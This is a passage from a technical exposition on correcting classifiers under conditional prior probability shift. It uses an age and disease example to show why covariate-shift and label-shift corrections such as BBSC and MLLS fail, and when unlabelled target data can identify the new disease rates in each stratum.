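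Often the more useful question is how far the disease rates can move before a decision becomes wrong. In the example, the uncorrected decisions for old people are the best possible as long as their disease rate lies between 25 and 87.5 percent. For young people, the range is 14.3 to 69.2 percent. The source rates are 40 percent for old people and 20 percent for young people, so the classifier tolerates large increases in both strata. But if the rate among young people falls from 20 to 14 percent, the classifier's decision becomes wrong for those with the symptom. A developer can calculate these ranges before collecting any target data and then judge whether the disease rates are likely to move outside them.

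Wrong decisions close to the threshold also add little to the error rate. The general reason, given in *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023), is that a classifier based on estimated posteriors can disagree with the best classifier only where the true margin is no larger than the error in the estimate. The paper deals with accuracy, so the threshold is one half, and each wrong decision raises the chance of an error by twice the true margin. For young people with the symptom, the target posterior is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, so the wrong decision raises their error rate by 0.2. They make up 7.5 percent of the population, so the overall error rate rises by 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015, from the lowest possible rate of 0.15 to 0.165. If a shift changed no posterior by more than 0.02, each wrong decision would add at most 0.04 to the chance of an error.

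Even when individual decisions change little, the probabilities can be wrong, and an average can hide the errors. In the target population, the uncorrected classifier's posteriors imply about 305 ill people, close to the true 300. But they imply 217 ill old people instead of 250, and 87 or 88 ill young people instead of 50, so the errors nearly cancel in the total. A hospital would have to check calibration separately for each age group to find them.

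### Features that almost determine the label

If the remaining features leave almost no doubt about the label, the disease rate adds little information. A source posterior of 0.99 for a young person corresponds to odds of 99. The shift in the example reduces the odds to 44 but the posterior only to 0.98. If the features determine the label completely, the posterior is zero or one and no finite offset changes it.

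Whether "almost" is close enough depends on the size of the shift. Suppose that 2 percent of young people are ill and the features do not distinguish them from the healthy ones. The classifier gives every young person a posterior probability of illness of 0.02, so it predicts that all of them are healthy and is right 98 percent of the time. If the disease rate among young people rose to 60 percent, it would be wrong about 60 percent of them.

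A classifier may also fail to learn to use the information its features contain about the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, so a classifier could be perfect by copying it. Another input, the attribute, agreed with the label in 90 percent of source cases but 10 percent of target cases. Its values were ten times as large as those of the label input. The remaining inputs were random noise.

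The model classified all its training examples correctly, but fewer than 40 percent of the target examples. It relied on the attribute and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. On new data, it was correct on about 90 percent of examples where the attribute and label agreed and about 30 percent where they did not. They agree in 10 percent of the target population, so the expected accuracy there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, in line with the measured result.

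Puli and colleagues trace the failure to the standard training method, which favours the classifier that separates the classes by the widest gap for a given size of its weights. An input with large values makes a wide gap possible with small weights, even if that input sometimes indicates the wrong class. Clear features therefore protect against a shift only if the classifier uses them, and perfect accuracy on the training data does not show that it does.

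### Equal error rates across the attribute

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use the weighted average of group errors to find classifiers whose performance does not change. Suppose a classifier, at every age, misses the same share of ill people and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people. The age distribution within each class then has no effect on that class's error rate. If the prior is also unchanged, the overall error rate stays the same, however much the disease rates at each age have changed. Balanced accuracy stays constant even if the prior changes, because it gives both classes equal weight.

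Fairness researchers call a slightly stronger form of this condition separation. It requires the whole distribution of a classifier's outputs, given the true label, to be the same for every value of the attribute. The classifier in the age example violates this requirement because it misses 10 percent of ill old people and 40 percent of ill young people.

A constant error rate can still be high. In the age example, only one useful compromise between the two ages is possible, and it involves some random decisions. The classifier would label as ill 72 percent of old people with the symptom, all young people with the symptom, and 13 percent of young people without it. At both ages, it would miss 35 percent of ill people and flag 22 percent of healthy people. Its error rate would be 0.26 in both populations, compared with 0.19 and 0.165 for the uncorrected classifier.

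Keeping the error rate constant sacrifices less accuracy when the label affects some part of the features that the attribute does not. Makar and D'Amour prove that, in this case, the best classifier among those with a constant error rate uses only that part and satisfies separation. They consider this plausible for pneumonia and a patient's sex, because pneumonia looks much the same in X-rays of men and women. It is not plausible for heart conditions and age, because the same condition can look very different in the electrocardiograms of a child and an adult. A later section covers training methods that aim for equal group errors, along with other methods for an unrecorded attribute.

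### The worst group as an upper bound

Even when none of these conditions holds, the target error cannot exceed the error rate of the worst group, because it is an average of the group error rates. In the age example, this bound is 0.4, the error rate for ill young people. The target data include everyone's age, which allows a tighter bound. Half the target population is old, with a group error of at most 0.3, and half is young, with a group error of at most 0.4. The overall error is therefore at most 0.35, whatever the new disease rates are.

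The bound can be far above the average error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Its test accuracy was 97.3 percent on average but 60.0 percent on the worst group. In a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 percent. Either classifier would do poorly on a target population made up mostly of its worst group, even if the pictures within each group looked the same as before.

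Developers have to estimate the group errors on labelled source data that they did not use for training. Sagawa and colleagues' networks were at least 99.9 percent accurate on the training data, even for the worst group. Reliable estimates can be hard to obtain because the worst group is often rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in the bird dataset showed waterbirds on land.

### If the classifier never sees the attribute

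Many classifiers receive only x, for example an X-ray without the patient's age or sex. The group error rates are still fixed, so the weighted average and the upper bound of the worst group hold as before. The posterior correction changes, because the classifier can no longer apply a different offset to each stratum. Sun and colleagues correct the joint probability of label and attribute instead, and then add up the results over all attribute values:

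q(y|x) ∝ sum over z of p(y,z|x) × q(y,z) / p(y,z)

The size of the correction now depends on x, because x may contain clues about the attribute. The formula also requires the share of each group in the whole population, q(y,z), whereas the formula with a visible attribute requires only the disease rate within each stratum.

In the age example, a classifier that uses only the symptom has a source posterior of 0.65 for people with the symptom and 0.10 for people without it. The target posteriors are 0.68 and 0.07, so both decisions remain correct. The error rate is 0.165, the same as for the uncorrected classifier that uses age, but here it is the lowest possible without age. Using age can lower it to 0.15. The posterior for people with the symptom rises only slightly because it averages a larger rise for the old and a large fall for the young.

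A classifier's probabilities can be wrong in the target population even if the disease rate within each age group stays the same. If everyone in the target population were young and the disease rate among the young stayed at 20 percent, the posterior for people with the symptom would fall from 0.65 to 0.60. Van Amsterdam gives the example of predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking causes both, so a change in the number of smokers changes how strongly yellow fingers indicate cancer. It also changes how common yellow fingers are among people with and without cancer, so neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) stays the same in the new population.

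Hiding the attribute also gives no protection if it can be inferred from x. When x determines z, only one term of the sum is left, and the correction is the same as if z were an input to the classifier. Makar and D'Amour tested this with chest X-rays. In their training data, 30 percent of patients had pneumonia, 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia were women, and 90 percent of the healthy patients were men. The network's only input was the images. The researchers varied the link between sex and pneumonia across six test sets while keeping the share of patients with pneumonia constant.

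When the link between illness and sex was the same as in training, an ordinary network separated ill from healthy patients better than the other models tested. Its performance fell quickly as the link weakened and then reversed, because it had learned to use signs of a patient's sex in the image. Sun and colleagues also varied the link between label and attribute, in chest X-rays and in coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and found that an uncorrected classifier's performance declined smoothly as the shift grew.

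## Why corrections for covariate shift and label shift fail

To correct a classifier under CPS, a developer has to estimate the new disease rate in each stratum, q(y|z). Of the two standard families of corrections, covariate shift methods instead estimate how common each combination of features has become, and label shift methods estimate how common each class has become. In the example with two age groups, both give no sign of failure and return nearly the same classifier they started with.

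### Reweighting for covariate shift

The standard correction for covariate shift retrains the classifier with the importance weights q(x,z)/p(x,z), an approach Lipton and colleagues trace to a 2000 proposal by Shimodaira. Kernel mean matching, which Teisseyre and Mielniczuk mention as a common technique, chooses the weights directly so that the weighted source features resemble the target features.

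In the age example, 100 young people have the symptom in the source population and 75 in the target population, so each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.75. The 60 ill people among them then count as 45 and the 40 healthy people as 30. The posterior probability of illness is still 45/75 = 0.6, but the correct value in the target population is 0.4. Weighting leaves the posterior unchanged for every combination of age and symptom, because the weight does not depend on the label. A classifier flexible enough to learn the source posteriors therefore still learns them from the weighted data.

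Weights do affect a model that is too simple to fit the posterior everywhere, because they determine where it fits best. If the classifier ignores age, for example, reweighting raises its posterior for people with the symptom from 0.649 to 0.653, while the true value is 0.68. Reweighting accounts for the larger share of old people among those with the symptom, but not for the new disease rates at each age.

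Monitoring can make this correction look like the right one. A drift alarm compares the features of source and target data and fires when they differ. Here the symptom rate among the young falls from 0.20 to 0.15, which is just statistically significant at the 5 percent level with 500 young people in each sample. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves a similar result for the internal representation that a fixed model computes from its inputs. When a class becomes more common in one group, the distribution of representations in that group changes, even though it stays the same within each class. An alarm based on a network's internal features can therefore fire too.

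The features have changed, but only because the disease rates have. A developer who reads the alarm as covariate shift will reweight the data and end up with the same posteriors as before. A cruder alarm that tracks only the overall symptom rate might not fire at all, because that rate rises only from 37 to 37.5 percent, and detecting the change would take roughly 75,000 people in each sample.

### Estimating the new prior from a confusion matrix

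Black-Box Shift Correction (BBSC), the method of Lipton and colleagues, needs only the classes that a classifier predicts, written ŷ. Under label shift, a fixed classifier flags the same share of ill people in both populations, and the same share of healthy people, because the features within each class have not changed. The share of target cases that receive each prediction is therefore

q(ŷ) = sum over y of p(ŷ|y) × q(y)

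The developer reads the left side off the unlabelled target data. The rates p(ŷ|y) form the confusion matrix, which held-out source data provide. With two classes, solving the equation gives

q(ill) = (share flagged in target − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists used a version of this estimator as early as 1966. It requires that the source data contain every class that occurs in the target data and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible when the classifier flags ill people at a different rate from healthy people. Under label shift, the estimate then converges to the true prior even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. Finally, the developer weights each source example by q(y)/p(y) and retrains the classifier.

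In the source population of the age example, the uncorrected classifier flags the 240 of 300 ill people who have the symptom, a detection rate of 0.8, and 130 of the 700 healthy people, a false-alarm rate of 0.186. In the target population it flags 37.5 percent of everyone. BBSC therefore estimates

q(ill) = (0.375 − 0.186) / (0.8 − 0.186) ≈ 0.308

The true prior is 0.3, so the estimate is close. But the resulting weights are 1.03 for ill people and 0.99 for healthy people, which leaves the classifier almost unchanged. The posterior for a young person with the symptom rises from 0.60 to 0.61, although the correct value is 0.40.

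Lipton and colleagues also use the predictions to detect a shift. If label shift is the only possible change, the prior has changed if and only if the share of cases with each prediction has changed. Under CPS, either can change without the other. In the age example, the flagged share rises slightly while the prior stays constant. If the disease rate instead fell from 40 to 20 percent among the old and rose from 20 to 44 percent among the young, the prior would rise to 32 percent while the flagged share stayed at exactly 37 percent.

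### Estimating the new prior by maximum likelihood

Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Saerens and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as an EM algorithm. It starts with the source prior as its guess for q(y) and repeats two steps:

- expectation: q(y|x,z) ∝ p(y|x,z) × q(y)/p(y), for each target case
- maximisation: new q(y) = average of q(y|x,z) over all target cases

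The developer does not have to retrain the classifier, because the last expectation step of EM gives the corrected posteriors. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck below the global maximum.

In the age example, the first round of MLLS gives a prior of 0.305, the average of the source posteriors over the target population. Later rounds raise it until it settles at 0.314. MLLS uses more information than BBSC, which counts only how many people have the symptom, because the posteriors in MLLS also depend on age. But extra information need not improve an estimate that rests on a false assumption, and here 0.314 is further from the truth than BBSC's 0.308.

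The table compares the posterior probabilities of illness. Reweighting for covariate shift gives the same values as no correction.

| Case | Uncorrected | BBSC | MLLS | True target value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, symptom | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.750 |
| Old, no symptom | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Young, symptom | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.400 |
| Young, no symptom | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.047 |

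Both corrections move old people's posteriors slightly towards the true values and young people's posteriors away from them. Neither correction changes any decision at a threshold of one half, so the error rate remains 0.165 instead of the attainable 0.15.

### What calibration can and cannot repair

MLLS averages predicted probabilities, so it depends on calibration more than BBSC does. If a network overestimates the probability of illness on average, MLLS mistakes the excess for a higher prior. A popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses T on held-out source data. This can reduce overconfidence, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that it often left the average probability of a class too high or too low. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant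 b for each class:

p(y|x,z) ∝ exp(score of y / T + b of y)

With this calibration, MLLS outperformed BBSC and its regularised variant on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. The paper also recommends setting the source prior in the EM formula to the average predicted probability on held-out source data instead of the share of labels. EM then returns the original prior when nothing has shifted, even if the probabilities are biased.

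In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that MLLS converges to the true prior under label shift if the classifier is strictly calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities instead of hard decisions, is invertible. Strict calibration means that among all cases that receive the same full list of class probabilities, the observed class shares match that list. They attribute BBSC's larger errors to the information it loses by reducing each list of probabilities to one predicted class. In their experiments, the mean squared error of MLLS was up to ten times lower than BBSC's.

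The age example meets both conditions. The classifier outputs the exact source posteriors, and its outputs differ between ill and healthy people. MLLS still converges to 0.314, because the proof also assumes label shift, which does not hold here. Neither better calibration nor more data would bring the estimate to 0.3.

### One class weight for two strata

A perfect estimate of the prior would not help either. With the true prior of 0.3, both class weights equal one, so the corrected classifier is identical to the uncorrected one.

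Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, point out that the log-odds offset is zero under covariate shift and the same for every case under label shift. Under CPS it differs between strata. In the age example, it is +0.41 for old people and −0.81 for young people. BBSC adds about 0.04 to the log-odds of both groups, and MLLS adds about 0.07. No single offset is right for both groups, and any nonzero offset moves one group's log-odds in the wrong direction.

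A class weight chosen to suit the young would multiply everyone's predicted odds of illness by 4/9. Young people with the symptom would then have the correct posterior of 0.40, but the posterior for old people with the symptom would fall to 0.47. The classifier would therefore classify these old people as healthy, although three quarters of them are ill.

If the multiplier lies between 1/2 and 2/3, every decision at a threshold of one half is the best possible, although the probabilities are still wrong. To get a multiplier in this range, a label-shift method would have to estimate a prior between about 0.18 and 0.22. The true prior is 0.3, so a more accurate estimate would give worse decisions.

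### A confusion matrix that changes with the age mix

BBSC's estimate of the prior is also slightly wrong, because the confusion matrix from the source data no longer applies to the target data. A larger share of ill people are old than before, and the classifier detects the illness more often in old people, so the detection rate rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.186 to 0.171 because a smaller share of healthy people are old. With these target rates, the equation would return exactly 0.3, but computing them requires target labels.

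The same problem occurs whenever a class combines cases of different kinds. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes it for a detailed label that an analyst reduces to two classes. Even if the distribution of the features given each detailed label stays the same, their distribution within a combined class changes if the mix of detailed labels in that class changes. Under CPS, "ill" likewise combines "old and ill" with "young and ill".

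The error is small in the age example only because the numbers nearly cancel. It is larger in the previous section's population where 80 percent of people are old. Only the age distribution has changed there, so the classifier is still calibrated and needs no correction. But it flags 47.2 percent of this population, so BBSC estimates a prior of 0.47, while the true prior is 0.36. Applying BBSC as a precaution would therefore double everyone's predicted odds of illness and raise the posterior for young people with the symptom from the correct 0.60 to 0.75.

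### When a label-shift correction still helps

A label-shift correction can remove part of the error if the disease rate rises at every age or falls at every age. Suppose it rises from 40 to 70 percent among the old and from 20 to 30 percent among the young. The odds should increase by a factor of 3.5 for the old and 1.7 for the young. BBSC estimates a prior of 0.487, close to the true 0.5, and multiplies everyone's odds by 2.2. All four posteriors move closer to their true values. For old people with the symptom, the posterior rises from 0.67 to 0.82, against a true value of 0.875. For young people with the symptom, it rises from 0.60 to 0.77, which overshoots the true 0.72.

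Adding the same number to everyone's log-odds reduces the error in a stratum if that number has the same sign as the stratum's own offset and is less than twice its size. The correction is therefore most useful when the prior has shifted a lot and the strata have moved together, and it is useless or harmful when the strata have moved in opposite directions.

When the goal is balanced accuracy, MLLS makes the same decisions as an uncorrected classifier that uses the source prior as its threshold. The threshold for balanced accuracy is the prior, and a label-shift correction multiplies the odds of the prior and the odds of every case by the same factor. A case is therefore above the new threshold exactly when it was above the old one.

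Teisseyre and Mielniczuk found that BBSC and MLLS often beat the uncorrected classifier on hospital data. In their experiments, they raised the disease rate in one age group and kept it constant in the other, so the overall disease rate (the prior) also rose. They set each method's threshold to the average of its own predicted probabilities. For the uncorrected classifier, that average is neither the source prior nor the target prior. MLLS therefore beats it because of the threshold, not because it ranks patients better.

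### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work improves the estimate of the prior without relaxing the assumption behind it. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses BBSC's sensitivity to small samples. The method treats both the confusion matrix and the prior as uncertain, shares information between similar classes, such as cars and buses, and returns a range of plausible priors instead of a single estimate. But it still assumes that the source confusion matrix applies to the target data, so with enough data from the age example, the range would narrow around 0.308 and exclude the true value.

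*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces the repeated averaging of EM with a running count of predicted classes. The count starts with the most confident predictions. The method then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the current class shares and adds the resulting class to the count. Because it uses only the most probable class of each case, it can work with weaker calibration than MLLS. It was more accurate than MLLS on two standard image datasets. However, it assumes that the share of each class that the classifier recognises stays constant, and it applies one set of class shares to everyone.

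Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum likelihood estimation of the prior tolerates a small share of outliers or contaminated target data, so label shift need only hold approximately. The bound on its error grows with the distance between the distribution of the target features and the closest distribution that label shift could produce. This robustness helps when only the prior is needed, but it does not carry over to individual predictions. In the age example, MLLS misses the prior by just 0.014 but misses the posterior for young people with the symptom by more than 0.2.

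Other estimators extend label shift to new kinds of data. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) and *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) both assume that the distribution of all features given the label stays fixed. The 2026 estimator of Mielniczuk and colleagues doesn't use posteriors, but it still outputs a single class prior. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows some of several source datasets to violate label shift. This could help a hospital with data from many places if the link between age and disease in some of them matches its own.

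Two recent methods avoid both problems by letting the correction depend on the attribute. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the same invariance as CPS, with demographic group as the attribute. They estimate a separate prior for each group, using either EM or the confusion matrix. The next section examines this approach.

Cheng and colleagues instead estimate importance weights that depend on both label and attribute:

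q(x,z,y) / p(x,z,y) = exp(a + b × z), with separate values of a and b for each label

If b is zero for every label, the formula reduces to label shift. If z is 1 for old people and 0 for young people, the formula can represent any change in the four group shares. In the age example, the correct weights are 1.25 for the old and ill, 0.83 for the old and healthy, 0.5 for the young and ill, and 1.125 for the young and healthy. Cheng and colleagues first fit a classifier to the source data, then choose a and b by maximum likelihood so that the weighted source data match the unlabelled target data.

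A simulation tested the method on artificial data in which the link between label and attribute reversed. The label and a binary attribute differed in 80 percent of source cases and agreed in 80 percent of target cases. With 500 source and 500 target cases, the uncorrected classifier was right 53.5 percent of the time and the corrected one 84.2 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for a classifier trained on target labels. The simulation favours the method, since the data satisfied the invariance exactly and the source classifier had the correct mathematical form. It also did not include BBSC or MLLS, so it shows the gain over no correction but not over a label-shift correction.

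## What unlabelled target data can reveal

The target data contain no diagnoses, but they can still reveal the new disease rate in each stratum, q(y|z), if the remaining features differ between ill and healthy people in that stratum. In the example with two age groups, the symptom is enough to recover both rates exactly.

### One equation for each stratum

Within a stratum, the target features are a mixture of the features of each class. CPS keeps the features of each class the same, so only the proportions of the mixture can change:

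q(x|z) = sum over y of p(x|y,z) × q(y|z)

The unlabelled target data give the left side, because they include everyone's age and symptom. The labelled source data give p(x|y,z). With two classes and one symptom, the solution within each stratum is

q(ill|z) = (target symptom rate − rate among the healthy) / (rate among the ill − rate among the healthy)

In the target population, 60 percent of old people and 15 percent of young people have the symptom. This gives

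- old: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5
- young: (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.1

These are the true rates, and the posterior correction formula turns them into the true posteriors. The calculation is BBSC applied to each age group as if it were a separate population. If x is an image, the developer uses a classifier's predicted class in place of the symptom and computes a confusion matrix for each age group. Asiaee and Aryan do this for demographic groups.

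The estimates are less exact in a finite sample. With 500 target cases in each age group, and ignoring errors in the source rates, their standard error is about 0.037 for the old and 0.032 for the young. A developer would have to label about 190 old people and 90 young people to get the same precision by counting diagnoses.

### When many disease rates fit

Suppose the symptom occurred in 30 percent of both ill and healthy old people. Then 30 percent of old people in the target population would have it, however many were ill. The equation becomes 0 = 0 × q(ill|old), which every disease rate satisfies. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, describes the same failure for any features independent of the label. An algorithm with a penalty term may still return a single answer, but as Choi points out, the penalty cannot supply the missing information.

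Choi uses "weak identification" for cases in which very different shifts produce features that are hard to tell apart at the available sample size. Suppose 35 percent of ill old people and 30 percent of healthy old people have the symptom. The equation now has a unique solution, but with 500 old people the estimate has a standard error of about 0.42, which makes it useless. Reducing the standard error to 0.037 would take about 66,000 old people.

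With more than two classes, unlabelled data may not determine the class proportions, even if every pair of classes differs. Suppose a symptom occurs in 10 percent of healthy people, 50 percent of people with a cold and 90 percent of people with flu. The symptom rate is then 50 percent both in a population where everyone has a cold and in one where half the people are healthy and half have flu.

### The general conditions

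Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring linear independence. If the attribute is known, their condition says that within each stratum, no class's feature distribution may be a weighted combination of the others:

if sum over y of c(y) × p(x|y,z) = 0 for every x, then every c(y) = 0

This condition makes the solution unique. If two different sets of class rates both produced the observed features, the differences between them would be weights c(y) that satisfy the equation without all being zero, which the condition rules out. In the colds and flu example, the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.5 satisfy it. Chen and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary, because without it there are always shifts that the data cannot identify.

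Comparing whole distributions of images is difficult, so Tasche gives a condition that uses a small table instead. The developer chooses as many functions of the features as there are classes, for example the classifier's posterior for each class. The table R(z) contains the source average of each function within each class and stratum:

R(z), row i, column j = average of function i among source cases with label j and attribute z

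If R(z) has full rank in every stratum, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others, the target features determine the joint distribution of features and labels. This condition depends only on the source distribution, so a developer can check it on held-out labelled data before collecting any target data.

With two classes, full rank means that x carries information about the label beyond what z already gives. If R(z) uses the true posteriors, its determinant is the difference between their average among the ill and their average among the healthy. This difference equals

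variance of p(ill|x,z) within the stratum / (p(ill|z) × p(healthy|z))

It is zero only when everyone in the stratum has the same posterior. In the source population, it is 0.35 for the old and 0.25 for the young.

x must add information about the label in every stratum. Tasche's lemma for two classes, as printed, requires this only in at least one stratum, which is weaker than the rank condition in his theorem. If the symptom were informative only among the old, the lemma's requirement would hold, but the unlabelled data would be consistent with any disease rate among the young, so a developer could correct the classifier only for old people.

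A stronger assumption about the form of the shift can fill such gaps. Cheng and colleagues assume a linear formula for the log of the importance weight. With d numerical attributes, x then has to be informative at only d + 1 suitably spread values of z. If age in years is the only attribute, two ages are enough, and the straight line determines the rates at all other ages. If the true change is not linear, the estimates can be wrong at ages where the data contain no information to correct them. The assumption does not help when z has only two values, because d + 1 is then two and x must still be informative at both.

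### Groups that are missing from the source

All these results assume overlap, which means that no group may occur in the target population if it is absent from the source:

if q(y,z) > 0, then p(y,z) > 0

If the source data contain no ill young people, the symptom rate among ill young people is unknown, so the equation for the young has two unknowns. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) study this situation under the same invariance as CPS in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*. One of their examples uses bird photographs, with no waterbirds on water among the labelled ones.

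The unlabelled data still limit the possibilities. Healthy young people cannot account for more people with a given feature than there are in the target population, so for every x

q(healthy|z) ≤ q(x|z) / p(x|healthy,z)

In the age example, 90 percent of healthy young people lack the symptom, and so do 85 percent of all young people in the target population. So at most 0.85/0.90 = 94.4 percent of the young people in the target population are healthy and at least 5.6 percent are ill, but these data don't limit how large the ill share could be.

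To get a single value, Ying and colleagues rely on an anchor set, a range of features that occurs in the visible group but never in the missing one. Using "no symptom" as an anchor set assumes that every ill young person has the symptom, and it gives a disease rate of 5.6 percent. In fact, 40 percent of ill young people lack the symptom, and the true rate is 10 percent. This assumption cannot be checked on the source data, because the source data contains nobody from the missing group.

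In their simulations, the source had three equally common groups and the target had a fourth. Their method was consistently more accurate than both the uncorrected classifier and a correction that assumed label shift. They also warn against training a network to make source and target features look alike, because this can match the missing group to a visible group with a different label.

### Choosing the attribute

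Tasche's nesting result shows that if the invariance holds for one set of attributes, it also holds for any larger set that contains it. Choosing a large set of attributes therefore seems safe, but leaving out an attribute that matters can make the invariance assumption false.

But splitting the attribute into more groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimates less precise. Adding sex to age turns two strata of 500 people into four of about 250, and the standard error among the young rises from 0.032 to 0.045. With five yes-or-no attributes there are 32 strata of about 31 people, and the standard error at the same symptom rates is 0.13, more than the disease rate. A regression across strata, as in CPSM, reduces the number of parameters but again requires an assumption about the form of the shift.

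A feature that moves into z also stops helping to identify the shift. If the symptom became part of the attribute, the age example would have no remaining features, and any disease rates would fit the unlabelled data. By the nesting result, if the assumption holds for a smaller set, it would still hold after a developer put every feature except one into z. That one feature would then have to distinguish the classes in every stratum.

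Under Tasche's definition, the attribute can be a function of several features. For example, if the change in disease rates depends on body mass index, the index can be z, while height and weight still provide any information the index leaves out.

### When the attribute has to be found

If the analyst does not know which features have shifted, the data must rule out explanations based on other features. Suppose the disease rate rises from 40 to 42 percent among the old and stays at 20 percent among the young. In a target population of 1,000, 276 old people and 100 young people then have the symptom, and 310 people are ill.

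Suppose an analyst wrongly takes the symptom as z and age as x. In the source population, among people with the symptom, 75 percent of the ill and 69 percent of the healthy are old. In the target population, 276 of the 376 people with the symptom are old, or 73.4 percent, so the equation implies that 72 percent of them are ill. The same calculation gives 27 percent for those without the symptom. This account puts the total number of ill people at 440 instead of 310, yet it fits the unlabelled data perfectly. An analyst who knows that the attribute is age can rule it out, but not from the data alone.

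Chen and colleagues' condition excludes such rivals by requiring the classes to remain distinguishable when the features in both the true shifted set and any rival set of permitted size are held fixed. The permitted size must be small because, if a set may contain more than half of the features, the true set and a rival can together cover all of them, leaving none to identify the shift.

Like SEES, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) searches for the shifted features under sparse joint shift, but it matches selected averages instead of whole distributions. Its estimates of target error were 30 to 70 percent better than those of earlier methods. Both methods still need the identifiability condition, because two explanations of the shift that produce the same feature distribution also produce the same averages.

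### What the features alone can test

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk left open how to test whether a shift in q(y|z) is statistically significant. No later paper appears to offer a test designed for CPS, but the equation for each stratum implies a simple one. When CPS holds and x is informative, the disease rate in a stratum has changed if and only if the distribution of x in that stratum has changed. A developer can therefore test for a shift by comparing the source and target distributions of x at each age.

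In the example, with 500 people of each age in each sample, the fall in the symptom rate among the young is just significant at the 5 percent level. The rise among the old is not quite significant, with a p-value of 0.055, but a joint test of both changes gives a p-value of 0.02. For images, the developer can compare the classifier's outputs instead, as Lipton and colleagues do under label shift, because single numbers are much easier to compare than whole images. The estimates of Cheng and colleagues are approximately normal in large samples, so the developer can use their standard errors to test whether the log-odds offset is zero.

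These tests assume CPS, but the features can also provide evidence against an assumption. Under label shift, the frequency of every combination of age and symptom must be consistent with a single prior. In the example, the share of old people with the symptom implies a prior of 36 percent and the share of young people with the symptom implies 12.5 percent, so the unlabelled data rule out label shift.

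CPS is harder to refute. With one yes-or-no symptom, CPS fits any target symptom rate between the rates of the healthy and the ill, because the equation then has a valid solution. A more detailed feature allows a stricter test. Suppose the symptom can be mild or severe, and severe symptoms occur in 5 percent of healthy old people and 60 percent of ill ones. If 60 percent of old people in the target population have the symptom but only 20 percent have it severely, the overall symptom rate implies a disease rate of 50 percent and the severe symptom rate implies 27 percent. No single disease rate fits both, so CPS must be false.

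Some violations leave no such trace. In the screening programme described earlier, the symptom rate among ill old people fell from 0.9 to 0.8. Half of the old people are ill, so 55 percent of them have the symptom, and the equation gives a disease rate of (0.55 − 0.30)/0.60 = 42 percent instead of 50. In general, for a single symptom, the error in the estimated disease rate is

[q(ill|z) × change in the rate among the ill + q(healthy|z) × change in the rate among the healthy] / (source rate among the ill − source rate among the healthy)

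Here the error is 0.5 × (−0.1) / 0.6 = −0.083. If the symptom rates of ill and healthy people differed by only 0.2, the same violation would cause an error of −0.25. Informative features therefore reduce the error from small violations as well as from small samples.

### Why covariate shift remains possible

Covariate shift allows the features to change in any way, as long as the source covers them, so unlabelled data that fit CPS also fit covariate shift. In the age example, CPS gives disease rates of 50 percent for the old and 10 percent for the young. Covariate shift keeps the source posteriors and gives 43 and 17.5 percent. Both match the target data exactly, but a young person with the symptom is more likely ill than healthy only under covariate shift.

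Tasche shows when the choice between them matters. He defines conditional distribution invariance as the case in which the remaining features keep their distribution within each stratum:

q(x|z) = p(x|z)

A developer can check this invariance without labels. If it holds and x is informative, CPS (with a possible change in the attribute's distribution) and covariate shift are either both true or both false. If both are true, the disease rates are unchanged and the classifier needs no correction. If the invariance fails and every class is possible for all feature values, at most one of them can be true. The age example is such a case because the symptom rates have changed at both ages.

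An unchanged feature distribution does not prove that the posterior is unchanged. In one of Tasche's counterexamples, every target posterior of one class is the square of the source posterior. In the age example, such a change would lower the posterior for young people with the symptom from 0.60 to 0.36. The CPS and covariate shift assumptions would both be false, but unlabelled data could not reveal this because the distribution of age or symptoms would stay the same.

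### What nobody can certify without target labels

Several papers from 2026 examine this limit for classifiers that have to meet a guarantee. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer a query only when they are confident enough. After a posterior shift of 5 percent severity, fresh labels restored the precision of the answers to 0.913, but the system then answered only about half as many queries. At 10 percent severity, the recalibrated system answered none. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3 percent of conditional shifts of 2.5 percent severity within 2,000 probes.

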